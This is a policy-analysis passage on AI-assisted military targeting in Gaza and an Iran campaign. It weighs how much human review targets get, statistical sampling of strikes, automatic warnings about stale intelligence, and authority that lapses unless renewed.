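Israel had already used AI-assisted targeting for years. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender helps identify people as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war in Gaza. He based this on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, and officers often used the time only to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, which would be about 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list.

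The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, because a hurried officer might spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination the rules require. Records of how long each approval took would settle much of the dispute.

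Twenty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. At 20 minutes per name, they would need 51 days. The war lasted two years, so the army could have found the time if it had been willing to strike more slowly at first. But people move, and information about them goes out of date within hours, so commanders had a reason not to wait. This makes Gaza a harder case than Minab, where the school had been in the same place for years.

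As in Iran, the number of targets was a poor guide to the political result. When a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Hamas was much weaker but still had armed men on Gaza's streets.

### Assessment in exercises

Exercises could show whether staffs keep judging their progress under pressure, but there is little published evidence. In *Rise to the Level of Creativity*, DeNeve, Quigley and Kay (2023), three officers from the 3rd Infantry Division, draw on the US Army's Warfighter exercises, ten-day simulations in which division and corps headquarters fight a large war. They found that staffs under stress keep assessing but tend to look less far ahead, which they call "a collapsed time horizon".

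This has another cause besides fatigue. An assessment helps a commander only if it arrives early enough to change the plan, but the further ahead a team predicts, the more likely it is to be wrong. A team that fears being wrong will report on current conditions instead. DeNeve and colleagues therefore want the chief of staff, who runs the headquarters, to back the assessment team and accept some mistakes.

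They also think that exercises exaggerate the problem, because a real war would leave more time than a ten-day simulation does. That may be true of a long ground war, but it seems less likely for an air campaign that hits 1,000 targets on its first day.

This is the experience of three officers from one division, who did not count how many staffs stopped assessing or when. The army could test whether a separate assessment cell helps by giving one to half the headquarters in an exercise, letting one indicator go wrong on the third day, and comparing how long each staff takes to notice.

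### Sampling and automatic warnings

No military seems to have published a trial of sampling at this speed, so the case for it still rests on argument, but the statistics are well understood. If 20 reviewers examined a random 400 strikes after the fact, they could spend 36 minutes on each and finish in a single day. If 10 percent of the sample were mistakes, the true rate would be between about 7 and 13 percent, whether the force had made 5,000 strikes or 50,000. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Reviewing a random sample is the least labor-intensive way to check it in a fast war.

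Sampling is much weaker as protection before a strike. If one of 1,000 targets is a school, a random check of 300 will miss it 70 percent of the time. Checking every target that looks risky and sampling the rest makes more sense. If 200 of the 1,000 have old files or stand near homes, and a thorough check takes 45 minutes, the reviewers can check all 200 and another 120 of the remaining 800. Even if they find no mistakes in those 120, the 680 unchecked targets could still contain about 18.

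Automatic warnings can pick out risky targets, but evidence from operations suggests that warnings people can dismiss don't work well when time is short. According to CNN's sources, the alerts about old intelligence worked before the Minab strike, and commanders went ahead anyway.

A stricter version, which is untested, would remove any target with an old file from the list until someone had confirmed it with a recent image. If 600 of the 1,000 opening targets had old files, 20 reviewers would need almost two days to check them at 45 minutes each. A commander counting on surprise might reasonably object to that delay on the eve of a war. The rules could let him override the block if he signed for each target, gave a reason and sent both to the assessment cell the same day. Signing for each one would at least make him notice how many targets nobody had checked.

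Neither version would have picked up the 2019 note about the school, because the note was in a system that wasn't linked to the main database. CSET found a similar problem in its case studies of ammunition supply and air planning, where much of the data that AI tools need is kept in units' own slides and spreadsheets. Connecting these records is dull work, but until it's done, no warning can be based on them.

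### Political reviews and authority that lapses

The clearest operational evidence about political review in this war comes from July, when Trump approved each day's strike plan for about two weeks, according to Anadolu's *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası* (2026). When he withheld approval on 24 July, the strikes stopped. In effect, the military's authority for the campaign lapsed every day unless he renewed it, although nobody seems to have designed this arrangement as a safeguard.

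The case supports requiring a fresh decision to continue a campaign, so that the bombing pauses if a busy leader does nothing. It gives less support to daily reviews. A daily meeting about a strike plan encourages leaders to discuss what to hit that night rather than whether ships are returning to the strait. Trump approved the plans day after day before Cooper's advice and the other concerns led him to reconsider the whole campaign. A weekly review could begin with the held-out indicators and leave the strike plan until the end.

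Laws that make authority lapse have a mixed record. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them or extends the deadline. When the 60 days ran out during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration kept American forces involved, arguing that their role did not amount to "hostilities". A terminal objective therefore needs to name the activities that must stop, such as air strikes or nominations by a ranking program, rather than rely on a word that lawyers can reinterpret. Germany's fixed-term deployments show that regular legislative votes can work, but those missions moved much more slowly than a modern air campaign.

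A limit measured in days may be too loose for a fast campaign, so a cabinet could authorise 14 days or 2,000 strikes, whichever came first. At the average pace in Iran, the force would reach the strike limit in about six days. At 1,000 strikes a day it would need a new decision every two days, and at 5,000 a day, about every ten hours. Ministers can't hold a serious review that often, so they would have to slow the force down or openly grant it a larger number. Either choice would make them responsible for the tempo. As far as the published record shows, this kind of limit is supported only by argument, as is a ranking program whose permission expires automatically.

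Commanders will worry that their authority will run out in the middle of a battle. The lapse should not apply to air defence or to troops under attack, and the cabinet can vote a day early. An enemy might still save its attacks for the hours around a vote, which is a good reason to keep the number of strikes secret.

### Whether automation frees staff for assessment

People who favour faster targeting can reasonably reply that if software does the routine work, more people are free to think about whether the war is going well. CSET reports that, using Maven, a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If the army moved 100 of the 1,980 people it no longer needed into review, they would have 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 targets, the same time as 20 reviewers have for each of 1,000.

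Fast software can also let planners use an assessment sooner. The American military plans its daily air missions on a 72-hour timeline, which CSET thinks AI could shorten. If judging a strike's effects also takes three days, the results can first inform missions flown six days after the strike. Cutting planning to one day would reduce that delay to four days. At 342 strikes a day, the force would then carry out about 1,370 strikes before it could act on what it had learned from the first, down from about 2,050. But if it used the time saved to strike 1,000 targets a day, the figure would rise to 4,000.

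The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time threat warnings take to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings save crews' lives, and the pilot soon finds out whether the warning was right.

The XVIII Airborne Corps result shows that automation can free up staff, but not that an army will assign them to assessment. The Pentagon cut its testing and civilian-harm offices while it expanded its use of AI. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A defence ministry could make this reassignment a condition of faster targeting, letting a command raise its daily ceiling on targets only after it had filled enough review posts to give each target 20 minutes.
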